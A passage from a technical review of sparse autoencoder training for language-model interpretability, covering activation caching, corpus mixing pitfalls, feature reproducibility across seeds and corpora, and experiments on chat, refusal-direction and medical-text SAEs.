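Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, but it probably doesn't for small models on cheap hardware. Karvonen, in *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, puts the cost of training six SAEs with 16,000 latents each on 200 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations at about $1.20. Caching those activations would take 0.9 terabytes. If cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, storing the cache for a month would cost about 15 times as much as the training run.

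A cache is most useful when researchers train many SAEs on the same activations at different times, for example when they decide to try another sparsity level after seeing the first results. If they know all the settings in advance, they can train the SAEs side by side on one stream of activations without storing anything on disk.

Reading from disk can also become the bottleneck, because an SAE processes a batch quickly. *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, a forum post about training from a cache, reports that data loading soon limited the speed more than computation did. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 gibibyte per second to avoid slowing the training of a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B. They used shared servers that read the data once for several training jobs. The jobs ran at different speeds, so they did not all receive the same data, or receive it in the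 same order. They thought the gain in efficiency well worth this drawback, but these differences would weaken an experiment that compares SAEs trained on slightly different mixes.

### What the software supports

SAELens, one of the main libraries, can run the model during training or train from a cache that a separate tool creates in advance. According to its documentation, caches can take up a great deal of disk space, and the caching and training settings must match. The standard configuration has a field for only one dataset. However, the training loop accepts any code that supplies batches of activations, so a researcher can write a short function that draws from several caches in chosen proportions.

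The *dictionary_learning* library uses an in-memory buffer. Its example sets the buffer size to 30,000 contexts, the same number that O'Neill and colleagues used. The buffer reads text from any iterator that outputs strings. To mix corpora, users supply an iterator that alternates between them in the proportions they want.

Sparsify, a library from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, computes activations as needed instead of caching them. According to the project's page, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, this allows training on very large models and datasets without storing activations, but makes it slower to try different settings on the same data. To mix corpora, users have to interleave the text beforehand.

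OpenMOSS's library has the most explicit support for several corpora, with a list of dataset sources in its configuration. Yet its guide says that the choice of pretraining corpus often has little effect on SAE training, without giving measurements. This claim concerns general-purpose corpora, so it may not apply to adding chat or medical text.

### Training repeatedly on a small cache

An SAE can be trained on the same cached activations more than once, and Koriagin and colleagues tested how small the cache can be. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on activations from one layer of Llama-3.1 8B reading FineWeb, with four dictionary widths and three training budgets. For each combination of width and budget, they did eight runs, ranging from one that used each activation once to one that made 128 passes through a small cache. All eight used the same number of training steps, so only the number of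 distinct activations varied.

Very small caches gave poor results. With 32,000 latents and a budget of 128 million activations, explained variance was 0.587 when the cache held 1 million distinct activations and 0.661 when it held 128 million. But the scores levelled off quickly as the cache grew. The next table shows the smallest cache that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance at the largest budget, 1.28 billion activations.

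| Latents | Best explained variance | Smallest sufficient cache | Passes through it | Disk space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would have taken 9.54 tebibytes, so storage fell by a factor of 8 to 64. In every row, the sufficient cache holds about 1,200 activations per latent.

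Koriagin and colleagues described the declining value of repetition with a formula from research on training language models with limited text:

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different activations, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and N_eff is roughly how many fresh activations would have been equally useful. R* sets how fast repeats lose their value. Its fitted value falls from about 24 for the narrowest dictionary to about 8 for the widest, so repeats lose value faster for wider SAEs. For 32,000 latents, R* is about 17, which makes 40 million activations used 32 times about as useful as 600 million fresh ones. That is about half of the 1.28 billion activations processed, but explained variance rises so slowly at this scale that the fitted law puts it only about 0.006 lower than with 1.28 billion fresh activations.

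The levelling off also appeared at two other layers, in three Qwen3 models and with two other SAE designs. Neither mathematical text nor Python code needed a smaller cache than FineWeb, despite being narrower in subject. At the same width and budget, 40 million activations were enough for FineWeb and Python code, and 80 million for mathematical text. The difference between the subjects may be an artefact of the cutoff, since the 40-million cache for mathematics missed it by only 0.0015, and the main grid had one training run per setting. Koriagin and colleagues tested each subject on more text of the same kind and did not test a mixture.

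Average explained variance is also a poor measure of how well an SAE captures rare concepts. If occurrences were independent, a concept with frequency p would be missing from a cache of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. For a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens and a cache of 20 million, this is about 14%. On average the cache would contain two examples, and over 64 passes the SAE would train on each of them 64 times. With fresh activations it would train on an average of 128 different examples. A dictionary with 16,000 latents probably has no room for a concept this rare, but the table is not a reliable guide for someone who adds specialised text to capture rare concepts.

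A second reason for caution is that Koriagin and colleagues compared scores, not the latents themselves, and Ghosh and colleagues found that good scores don't guarantee the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues limited the data differently, keeping only a set fraction of the activations (as little as 1%) each time their buffer refilled. The same could be done with a cache. Storing one activation in ten from ten times as many documents takes no more disk space and covers more varied text, but the model must process ten times as many tokens.

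### One cache per corpus

If each corpus has its own cache, researchers can set the training mix in the code that draws batches. Suppose they want to compare eleven mixes of chat and web text, from 0% to 100% chat in steps of ten points, using 500 million tokens per mix. Streaming the mixes one after another would mean running 5.5 billion tokens through the language model. Caching 500 million tokens from each corpus would require running only 1 billion, and the two caches would take up 4.6 terabytes for one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

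Caches also make comparisons between mixes cleaner. If each cache has a fixed random order, the 20% mix can use the first 100 million chat activations, and the 40% mix can use those same activations plus the next 100 million. The two SAEs then differ in their share of chat rather than in which chats were sampled. Starting both from the same weights removes another accidental difference. The researcher can also set aside part of each cache and measure the error on each corpus separately, which shows whether lower error on chat came with higher error on web text.

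Caching activations does not change the SAE's training objective. The same activations in the same order produce the same training steps whether they are read from disk or from memory, apart from any rounding when they were saved. But a cache fixes the model, layer, context length and formatting, so changing any of these means running the model again.

Activations cached separately for each corpus can still differ slightly from those in a mixed stream. If a pipeline packs documents from different corpora into the same context, a chat may follow a web page. The page then influences the chat's activations unless the pipeline blocks attention between documents. This cannot happen with separate caches, so a study that compares them with such a stream changes the text preceding some documents as well as the storage method.

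### Errors that can look like effects of the mix

Several pipeline mistakes can produce differences that a researcher might attribute to the corpora. Koriagin and colleagues measured the effect of repetition within single corpora. The other claims below are based on arithmetic and reasoning from how the pipelines work.

The simplest mistake is to read the corpora one after another and rely on the buffer to mix them. If the buffer keeps half its contents at each refill, then after a switch from web text to chat, the web share falls to 50% at the first refill, 25% at the second and about 3% at the fifth. With a buffer of 100,000 activations, five refills take about 250,000 training activations out of a run of 500 million, so nearly every batch would come from one corpus.

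Training settings change over a run, so the order of the corpora can matter even if each has the right number of tokens. McDougall and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 50,000 steps, or about 205 million activations. The recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread lowers the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of training. If the corpora came one after another under such settings, the first would train with a weak penalty and the last with shrinking updates. Some methods also try to revive latents that have stopped firing. In SAELens' sample settings, a latent counts as dead after 1,000 steps without firing, or about 4 million activations, so a latent for Python code could be counted as dead during a long stretch of chat. Drawing every batch from all the caches in fixed proportions avoids these problems.

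Another common error concerns the unit of sampling. OLMo-core's *Data Mixing*, the documentation of a tool for training language models, distinguishes between mixing by token, by document and by instance (a training sequence). These can give very different results. If a researcher takes equal numbers of chats and web pages, with 200 tokens in each chat and 1,000 in each page, the share of chat tokens is

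200 / (200 + 1,000) = 1/6

If pages average five times as many tokens as chats, and the mix has one chat per page, a concept found only in chat appears a third as often in the combined data as it would if half the tokens came from chat. An even split of tokens would need five chats for every page.

Context length can change this share again. If each document has its own context and the pipeline truncates it to 128 tokens, every chat and every page supplies 128 tokens, so the mix is even. Moving to contexts of 1,024 tokens reduces the chat share from a half to a sixth with the same documents. A researcher who then saw worse reconstruction on chat might blame the longer contexts, when the smaller chat share could be the cause.

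Length also affects the activations, because a token late in a long document has more text before it. If the chats are short and the web contexts are long, the chat activations come mostly from early positions. O'Neill and colleagues excluded tokens before a fixed position from their analyses to reduce such effects. Ready-made datasets can introduce the problem without the user noticing. In SAELens's list of pre-tokenised corpora, one version of OpenWebText for Llama 3 has contexts of 8,192 tokens, while a version of TinyStories for Llama 3.2 has contexts of 128. Comparing SAEs trained on the two changes the context length by a factor of 64 as well as the subject matter, unless the researcher sets a common length.

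Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. If the pipeline joins the messages without those markers, the input looks more like a transcript on a web page, and the model's activations may lack whatever is specific to answering a user. An SAE trained on those activations could miss such features even if chat makes up a large share of its data. Some tokenisers class the turn markers as special tokens, so a filter that drops activations at all special tokens would also remove those at the markers. Who wrote the replies may also matter. The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many chatbots, whereas McDougall and colleagues kept only the users' prompts and had the Gemma models write new replies.

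Differences in activation length between corpora can also change the effective mix, and a single scaling constant for the whole dataset doesn't remove them. If chat activations are 1.5 times as long as web activations, and the SAE makes the same relative error on both, each chat token adds 2.25 times as much squared error. An even mix then behaves as if 69% of the tokens were chat. Scaling each corpus separately would restore the balance, but users of the SAE would have to decide which scale applies to a new text. Scaling every activation to length 1 avoids that choice but discards any information in the length.

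The scaling constant depends on the mix. If the researcher recalculates it after adding chat activations with large norms, the web activations become smaller relative to λ, and the SAE will tend to use fewer latents on web text. This change in sparsity could then be mistaken for an effect of chat data on web features. Using the same constant for every mix removes this cause of sparsity differences, and comparing SAEs at equal L0 is a further safeguard. How much the norms differ between corpora depends on the model and the layer, but anyone with the caches can measure it in one pass over them.

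Finally, a small corpus can run out before training ends, and the larger its share of the mix, the more often it has to be repeated. O'Neill and colleagues' medical collection contains about 50 million tokens. In a run of 1.28 billion tokens, giving a corpus of that size a 10% share means about 2.6 passes through it, and a 50% share means almost 13, while the SAE might see each web activation only once. This repetition is often easy to miss in code, as in the SAELens example with film reviews, which restarts the dataset when it ends. Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that a few passes do little harm to average reconstruction, but 13 passes through 50 million activations may be too many for a wide dictionary.

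Activations can also repeat within a corpus that the SAE sees only once. In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and those before it, so identical openings produce identical activations. If every 200-token chat begins with the same 50-token instruction to the assistant, a quarter of the chat activations are copies of the same 50 vectors, even if the mix contains the intended share of chat.

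## Do dictionaries trained on different corpora contain the same features?

The simplified model of an SAE predicts that moderately changing the training mix preserves the latents for common concepts and replaces those for rare ones. To test this, researchers have to decide when a latent in one SAE is the same as a latent in another. They also need to know how much two SAEs trained on the same corpus differ.

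### Matching latents by direction

A latent's position in the dictionary is no help, because the order of the latents is arbitrary. Most researchers compare decoder directions, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Nearest matching takes each latent in one SAE and finds the most similar latent in the other, even if that latent is already matched to another. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. In both methods, a pair counts as a match if its similarity reaches a threshold, often 0.7.

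Here are invented similarities between two SAEs, A and B, with three latents each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Nearest matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. All three similarities are above 0.7, so 100% of A's latents have a match. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, with a total similarity of 2.30. The similarity between A2 and B2 is below the threshold, so only two of the three pairs count and the shared feature ratio is 67%. This could happen if A splits a concept that B covers with one latent.

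Nearest matching can also give a different answer when it runs from B to A. The latent nearest to B2 is A2, with a similarity of 0.60, so only two of B's three latents have a match. The number of matches also depends on the threshold. Both methods find one match at 0.9 and three at 0.6.

A similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, the closest of 12,288 random directions to a given one would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. But 0.7 still corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and each direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. A match at 0.7 is therefore good evidence that two latents are related, but weaker evidence that they capture exactly the same feature. *Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritise consistent features, and proposes measuring consistency by a mean correlation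 between dictionaries, which needs no threshold.

The two ways of matching have given almost the same results. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that switching between them barely changed the fraction of shared latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a 98% overlap between the sets of latents that the two methods matched. Both checks compared SAEs of equal width trained on the same corpus. The methods could disagree more across corpora, where one SAE may have split many concepts that the other has not.

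### How much changes with the seed alone

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed for the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared only if one-to-one matching on the encoders and one-to-one matching on the decoders both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of latents were shared between two seeds for SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M.

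Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents without a partner. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each still had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on an automated test. The algorithm paired it with a latent that had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on small groups of characters inside longer words.

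Paulo and Belrose also found that wider dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they attributed the differences to the many local optima of the SAE loss and concluded that SAEs do not uncover a universal set of features.

Gerasimov and colleagues agree that individual latents often don't reappear, but argue that the differences between seeds are less arbitrary than they look. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens of FineWeb in the same order each time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

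The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still had a much larger effect on reconstruction and next-token loss. Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of descriptions of stable latents.

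Yet the unstable latents from different seeds occupied similar regions of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other SAEs well. Two SAEs can share such a subspace even if their individual latents point in different directions within it. In an artificial dataset where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

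However, the subspaces in GPT-2 are much larger than a plane. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59% to 65%). A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of a direction's squared length, so some agreement between seeds is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their evidence supports one mechanism for instability but doesn't prove that it explains every unstable latent. All 96 SAEs were trained on the same corpus, so the experiment also can't show whether different text would produce the same subspaces. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that agreement on subspaces should depend less on the starting weights than agreement on single directions does, but that prediction is also about seeds rather than corpora.

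The overlap between seeds depends on how the SAE is trained. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, though they reconstructed worse than TopK SAEs. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrained the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one, which made dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B more similar across seeds. A match rate between corpora therefore means little without a seed comparison for the same SAE design, width and amount of training.

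A comparison that changes the corpus but keeps the same starting weights could also overstate how much the two corpora have in common. Brzozowski and Chung argue that archetypal SAEs appeared stable because every run had the same initialisation. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from one seed.

### Changing the corpus

The most direct comparison of corpora is a set of experiments on GPT-2 small that a researcher posted on a forum in February 2025. The table shows the share of latents whose similarity to their nearest match in the other SAE exceeded a fixed threshold. Each SAE had 12,288 latents.

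| What differed | Latents with a match |
| --- | --- |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6.21% |
| TinyStories and The Pile | 11.48% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.45% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.48% |
| Two seeds, both on OpenWebText | 54.85% |
| Two seeds, both on TinyStories | 55.65% |

The layer, SAE design, number of active latents, context length and learning rate were the same for each pair of corpora. The SAEs for The Pile and RedPajama also had the same seed, yet they had only about half as many matches as two SAEs trained on a single corpus with different seeds. Changing the number of active latents from 16 to 64 had a smaller effect, with 43% of latents still matching on OpenWebText and 33% on TinyStories.

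The shared seed probably makes the corpora look more alike than they are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that an SAE's loss can level off while its decoder directions are still close to their random starting points. If two latents start from the same direction, drift independently and each keep a similarity of 0.8 with it, their similarity to each other is about 0.64. That is close to the usual threshold of 0.7, and it comes from the shared starting direction rather than the training text.

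The ranking of the corpora is plausible, since TinyStories, the narrowest corpus, has the fewest matches with the others. An SAE trained on children's stories doesn't need latents for legal citations or Python code, so it can use more of its latents for finer distinctions within stories. However, the matching ratios alone don't show which latents were lost, so they don't test the prediction that latents for rare concepts disappear while those for common concepts remain.

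The experiment also lacks an important control, a pair of SAEs trained on separate samples of the same corpus. Without it, the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the kind of document and how much from the particular documents. The dictionaries were also still changing during training, since an SAE saved after 100 million tokens matched only about 70% of the latents in one saved after 400 million. The experiment used one small model and few runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the gap between 29% and 55% is large enough that the corpus probably matters, at least for this SAE design and training length.

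### Good reconstruction with different latents

The results looked much better when the same researcher tested each SAE on text from the other corpora. Explained variance stayed close to 1 for SAEs trained on web text and tested on other web text. SAEs trained on TinyStories reconstructed activations from the other corpora poorly.

SAEs were considerably less accurate on other corpora, even though explained variance stayed high. Even among the web corpora, the squared error and the increase in the model's prediction loss were two to three times as high as on the SAE's training corpus. If explained variance is 0.98 on the training corpus and activations vary equally on both corpora, tripling the squared error lowers explained variance only to 0.94. Whether that is good generalisation depends on what the SAE is for.

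Reconstruction could carry over because the two dictionaries describe the same space with different directions, as Gerasimov and colleagues describe for dictionaries trained with different seeds. But an SAE can also reconstruct well without learning the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while forcing every decoder direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This lowered explained variance by only about 6%. On artificial data with a realistic mix of common and rare features, SAEs of four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

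### Training on text the model wrote itself

If the corpus matters this much, one option is to have the language model generate it. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text, collected roughly 100 million tokens of what it wrote, and trained TopK SAEs on the result. They hypothesised that SAEs become unstable when the training text is out-of-distribution for the language model, either because the text is unlike the model's own training data or because it is too difficult for the model.

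Cho and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with two seeds per corpus and measured the shared feature ratio using one-to-one matching and a threshold of 0.7. These ratios compare two SAEs trained on the same corpus, so they measure reproducibility and do not show whether different corpora produce the same features. Because the Pythia models had no instruction tuning, they used three collections of instructions and answers as the out-of-distribution text. They also tried text written by the other Pythia model.

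| SAE training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the model itself | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61.1% | 12.8% |
| Written by the other Pythia model | 68.9% | 22.9% |

On Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN gives a clearly lower ratio than text the model wrote itself. The larger model fits the hypothesis better, since all three instruction datasets lower its ratio. But text from Pythia 1.4B lowers it about as much as Alpaca does, although both Pythia models were trained on The Pile. Cho and colleagues take this as further evidence that unfamiliar text reduces stability. It could equally mean that some other property of the text matters, because it would be odd if text from a model trained on the same data were as unfamiliar as an instruction dataset. Each ratio comes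 from a single pair of seeds, so the smaller differences could also be noise.

The difference between the two models is far larger than most of the differences between corpora. Part of this difference may come from the training settings. The SAEs for Pythia 2.8B were trained on the same number of tokens, but with half the learning rate, slightly more latents and more active latents per token. Longer training increases the overlap between seeds, and these SAEs may have been less fully trained.

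Against web text, self-written text lost its advantage:

| Model | Self-written | The Pile | FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Both web corpora did better on every model except GPT-2, where only one did. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what the models can do. The models' own writing was less varied in at least one respect, as the first words of Gemma 2B's texts used only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

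This is the most direct suggestion in these experiments that diverse text makes features more reproducible, but it is an explanation after the fact, and Cho and colleagues did not vary diversity while holding other properties of the text constant. The earlier GPT-2 experiments are also evidence against a simple version of the idea. At a width of 12,288, SAEs trained with different seeds on the narrow TinyStories corpus agreed as often as those trained on OpenWebText. A narrow corpus can apparently produce a reproducible dictionary, even one that has little in common with dictionaries from other text.

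Cho and colleagues also tested reconstruction across corpora, using The Pile, FineWeb, OpenWebText, TinyStories and the self-written text. SAEs trained on FineWeb damaged the model's predictions significantly more and generalised less well overall than those trained on self-written text. SAEs trained on The Pile performed about as well as those trained on self-written text. The Pile's mixture of document types may not explain its advantage over FineWeb, which contains only web pages, because the self-written text matched The Pile without any deliberate mixing. The reconstruction results also use only one seed per SAE.

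Two other measures support self-written text more strongly. One is the fake feature ratio, the percentage of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in random sequences. Cho and colleagues regard these latents as artefacts because random sequences have no meaning to detect. Self-written text gave a lower ratio than both web corpora in five of seven models, all except the two Pythia models.

The absolute differences are small. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the ratio was 0.42% with self-written text and 0.53% with The Pile, or about 68 and 88 latents out of 16,384. For LLaMA 3.2 1B, it was about five latents with self-written text, six with The Pile and nine with FineWeb. A latent that fires on a tenth of random tokens may well be hard to interpret, but the test doesn't show that the model lacks a corresponding feature. A latent for token position, for example, could correctly fire on random text.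 Cho and colleagues did not examine what the latents represented.

The other measure is probing. For each of six models, Cho and colleagues trained probes for sentiment in film reviews, grammatical acceptability and sentiment in Yelp reviews. SAEs trained on self-written text gave the best accuracy in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task, compared with an expected six if the three corpora were equally good. But 11 of the 12 wins were by less than one percentage point, while the largest loss, on film reviews with Gemma 2B, was by nearly seven. Average accuracy across all 18 combinations was 81.0% for self-written text, 80.9% for FineWeb and 80.8% for The Pile.

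Training on self-written text did give better results on grammatical acceptability for all six models, so that effect may be real. The probes in these 18 comparisons used the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, averaged over the text, rather than the latents, so they measure how much task information survives reconstruction. An SAE could do well on this test without having any latent that corresponds to sentiment or grammar.

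### Can latents describe the text more than the model?

Another way to look for corpus artefacts is to train SAEs on a language model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on activations from trained and randomised Pythia models, using 100 million tokens of RedPajama. A random network has learned no concepts, so any readable latents must come from the text, the architecture or, in versions that kept the trained token vectors, those vectors.

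A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether highlighted tokens in new passages fitted the descriptions. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially in the larger models. The scores were close to chance in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector. This suggests that latents in a random network are interpretable because a word such as "bank" starts with the same vector every time, and the random layers preserve enough of that regularity for an SAE to learn a latent for the word.

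The scores didn't reflect a difference between the latents in the random and trained models. In the random models, most latents fired on one or a few distinct tokens, at every depth. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they captured more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues claim that a good average interpretability score isn't evidence of learned computation. They explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, though the paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested a stronger claim.

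Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that text is a special case because its words are already sparse and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be sparse in the record of moves. A test built around a particular concept may therefore distinguish trained models from random ones even when an average readability score does not.

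Reproducibility across seeds distinguishes trained models from random ones better than interpretability scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, where SAEs could still get high interpretability scores. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable. In the trained GPT-2, a large group of latents remained stable over a wide range of matching thresholds. The trained model's unstable latents resemble those that Heap and colleagues found in random models, since both tend to respond to particular tokens or fragments of words.

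This is a useful reply to Heap and colleagues, but changing the seed can't rule out artefacts of the corpus. For example, every seed may learn the merged latent for legal vocabulary and formal tone from the same contracts. Latents that reappear across corpora are better candidates for features of the model, provided that the SAEs start from different weights and the corpora don't share the same correlations. But a latent found with only one corpus isn't necessarily an artefact, since it may capture a real feature that the other text never activated.

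## Controlled experiments with chat, medical and other specialised text

Counting matched latents shows that changing the corpus changes the dictionary, but not whether the new dictionary is better. To judge that, researchers need a concept they already know the language model represents, so they can check which SAE captures it. A 2024 forum post described such an experiment, with refusal as the concept.

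### Refusal in a small chat model

The group trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using The Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, and each was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers put both corpora into Qwen's chat format, presenting each Pile document as a user message, so both training sets included the markers that separate turns.

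They then tested each SAE on both corpora:

| SAE training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in the model's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 |
| The Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 |
| Chat | The Pile | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 |

Each SAE did better on its own corpus while using fewer latents per token. Extra latents normally make reconstruction easier, so the gaps would probably be wider at equal L0. Small gaps would be unreliable because each score is an average over only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens, but the gaps here are not small.

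The chat SAE did worse on unfamiliar text than the Pile SAE. On chat, the Pile SAE raised the model's loss by 0.11 more than the chat SAE did. On The Pile, the chat SAE raised it by 0.34 more than the Pile SAE did, about three times as much. Explained variance shows little of this asymmetry, since the two SAEs differ by 5.7 points on chat and 6.7 points on The Pile.

For the main test, the group used earlier research which had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely determines whether the model refuses a request. To compute this refusal direction r, they took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation at the last token of the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They then replaced every activation with an SAE's reconstruction and did the same subtraction. The decoder's bias vector cancels out, which leaves

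r̂ = W_dec × (average f(x) on harmful − average f(x) on harmless)

Each latent's coefficient is how much more strongly it fires at the end of harmful instructions than at the end of harmless ones. The chat SAE's r̂ was much closer in direction to r than the Pile SAE's.

An SAE could pass this test by spreading refusal over hundreds of latents, which would do little to help anyone understand refusal. So the group kept only the k latents with the largest coefficients, refitted those coefficients, and measured the remaining error as a share of the squared length of r. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reach a lower error than the chat SAE did with one.

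The latents fit this result. The two chat SAE latents with the largest coefficients fired at the end of harmful requests. The top two in the Pile SAE fired at the ends of assistant replies and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent whose direction was closest to r fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent harm in general rather than harmful requests. The researchers suggest this is because The Pile has plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions. The chat SAE's closest latent to r also steered the model's refusals more effectively than the Pile SAE's.

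The Pile SAE may also have done badly partly because its training data contained few instruction endings, whether the instructions were harmful or not. The refusal direction comes from the last token of an instruction. Instructions end every few hundred tokens in a chat corpus, but a Pile document formatted as one long instruction has at most one ending. A third SAE, trained only on the users' messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, also beat the Pile SAE with just 100 million tokens, but that corpus is full of instruction endings too. Training on chats with the harmful requests removed would separate the two explanations.

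The group also asked whether the corpus or the model mattered more. They trained two further SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which has no chat training, and tested all four on the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on chat did better than the chat-model SAE trained on The Pile, so for this concept the corpus mattered more than the version of the model.

This is good evidence that a medium-sized SAE can miss an important concept because of its training text, but it comes from one small model, one SAE design and one SAE per dataset. Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the seed can replace more than half the latents, so the comparison between the best single latents could change with another seed. The overall reconstruction of r is less sensitive to the seed because it does not depend on any one latent.

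### Larger chat models

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, ran a similar comparison on seven Llama and Qwen chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of training data, with 40.96 million tokens of each:

- Pile documents packed end to end into blocks of 2,048 tokens
- instructions and conversations from five public collections, packed in the same way
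- the same conversations, each in its own context

The test text was 5,000 held-out conversations. ReLU SAEs trained on packed conversations had lower reconstruction error than those trained on packed Pile text in all 40 combinations of model, layer and width. The reduction ranged from 1% to 72%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 7% at layer 4 and 21% at layer 25.

The readability scores are weaker evidence that the corpus is what matters, because most of the improvement over Pile text came from not packing conversations together. GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 5, how clear the pattern was in the five passages that most activated each latent. On Llama-3.2-3B, 7.0% of latents scored 4 or 5 with Pile text, 10.2% with packed conversations and 21.1% with separate conversations.

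Li and colleagues attribute the poor results with packing to the model's attention to unrelated earlier text. When they cut the longer contexts in the unpacked condition to 2,048 tokens, almost all the advantage in reconstruction remained, which suggests that context length was not responsible. Putting 512 unrelated tokens in front of each conversation also made the training gradients noisier. These results are decent evidence for their explanation, and they mean that a researcher who switches from packed web text to separate chats changes both the kind of text and whether it is packed.

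The JumpReLU results are harder to interpret. At layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B, the narrower SAE trained on separate conversations had about 25 times the error of the one trained on The Pile, while the wider SAE had a slightly lower error than its Pile counterpart. Li and colleagues fixed the sparsity coefficient instead of L0, so the number of active latents may have differed greatly between runs. They also used one seed and tested reconstruction only on conversations, so they didn't measure what the chat-trained SAEs lost on other text.

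### Medical text

O'Neill and colleagues make the strongest claim for narrow data, arguing that the field should move from general SAEs to domain-specific ones. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using about 195,000 medical questions with answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs and recovered more of the model's loss.

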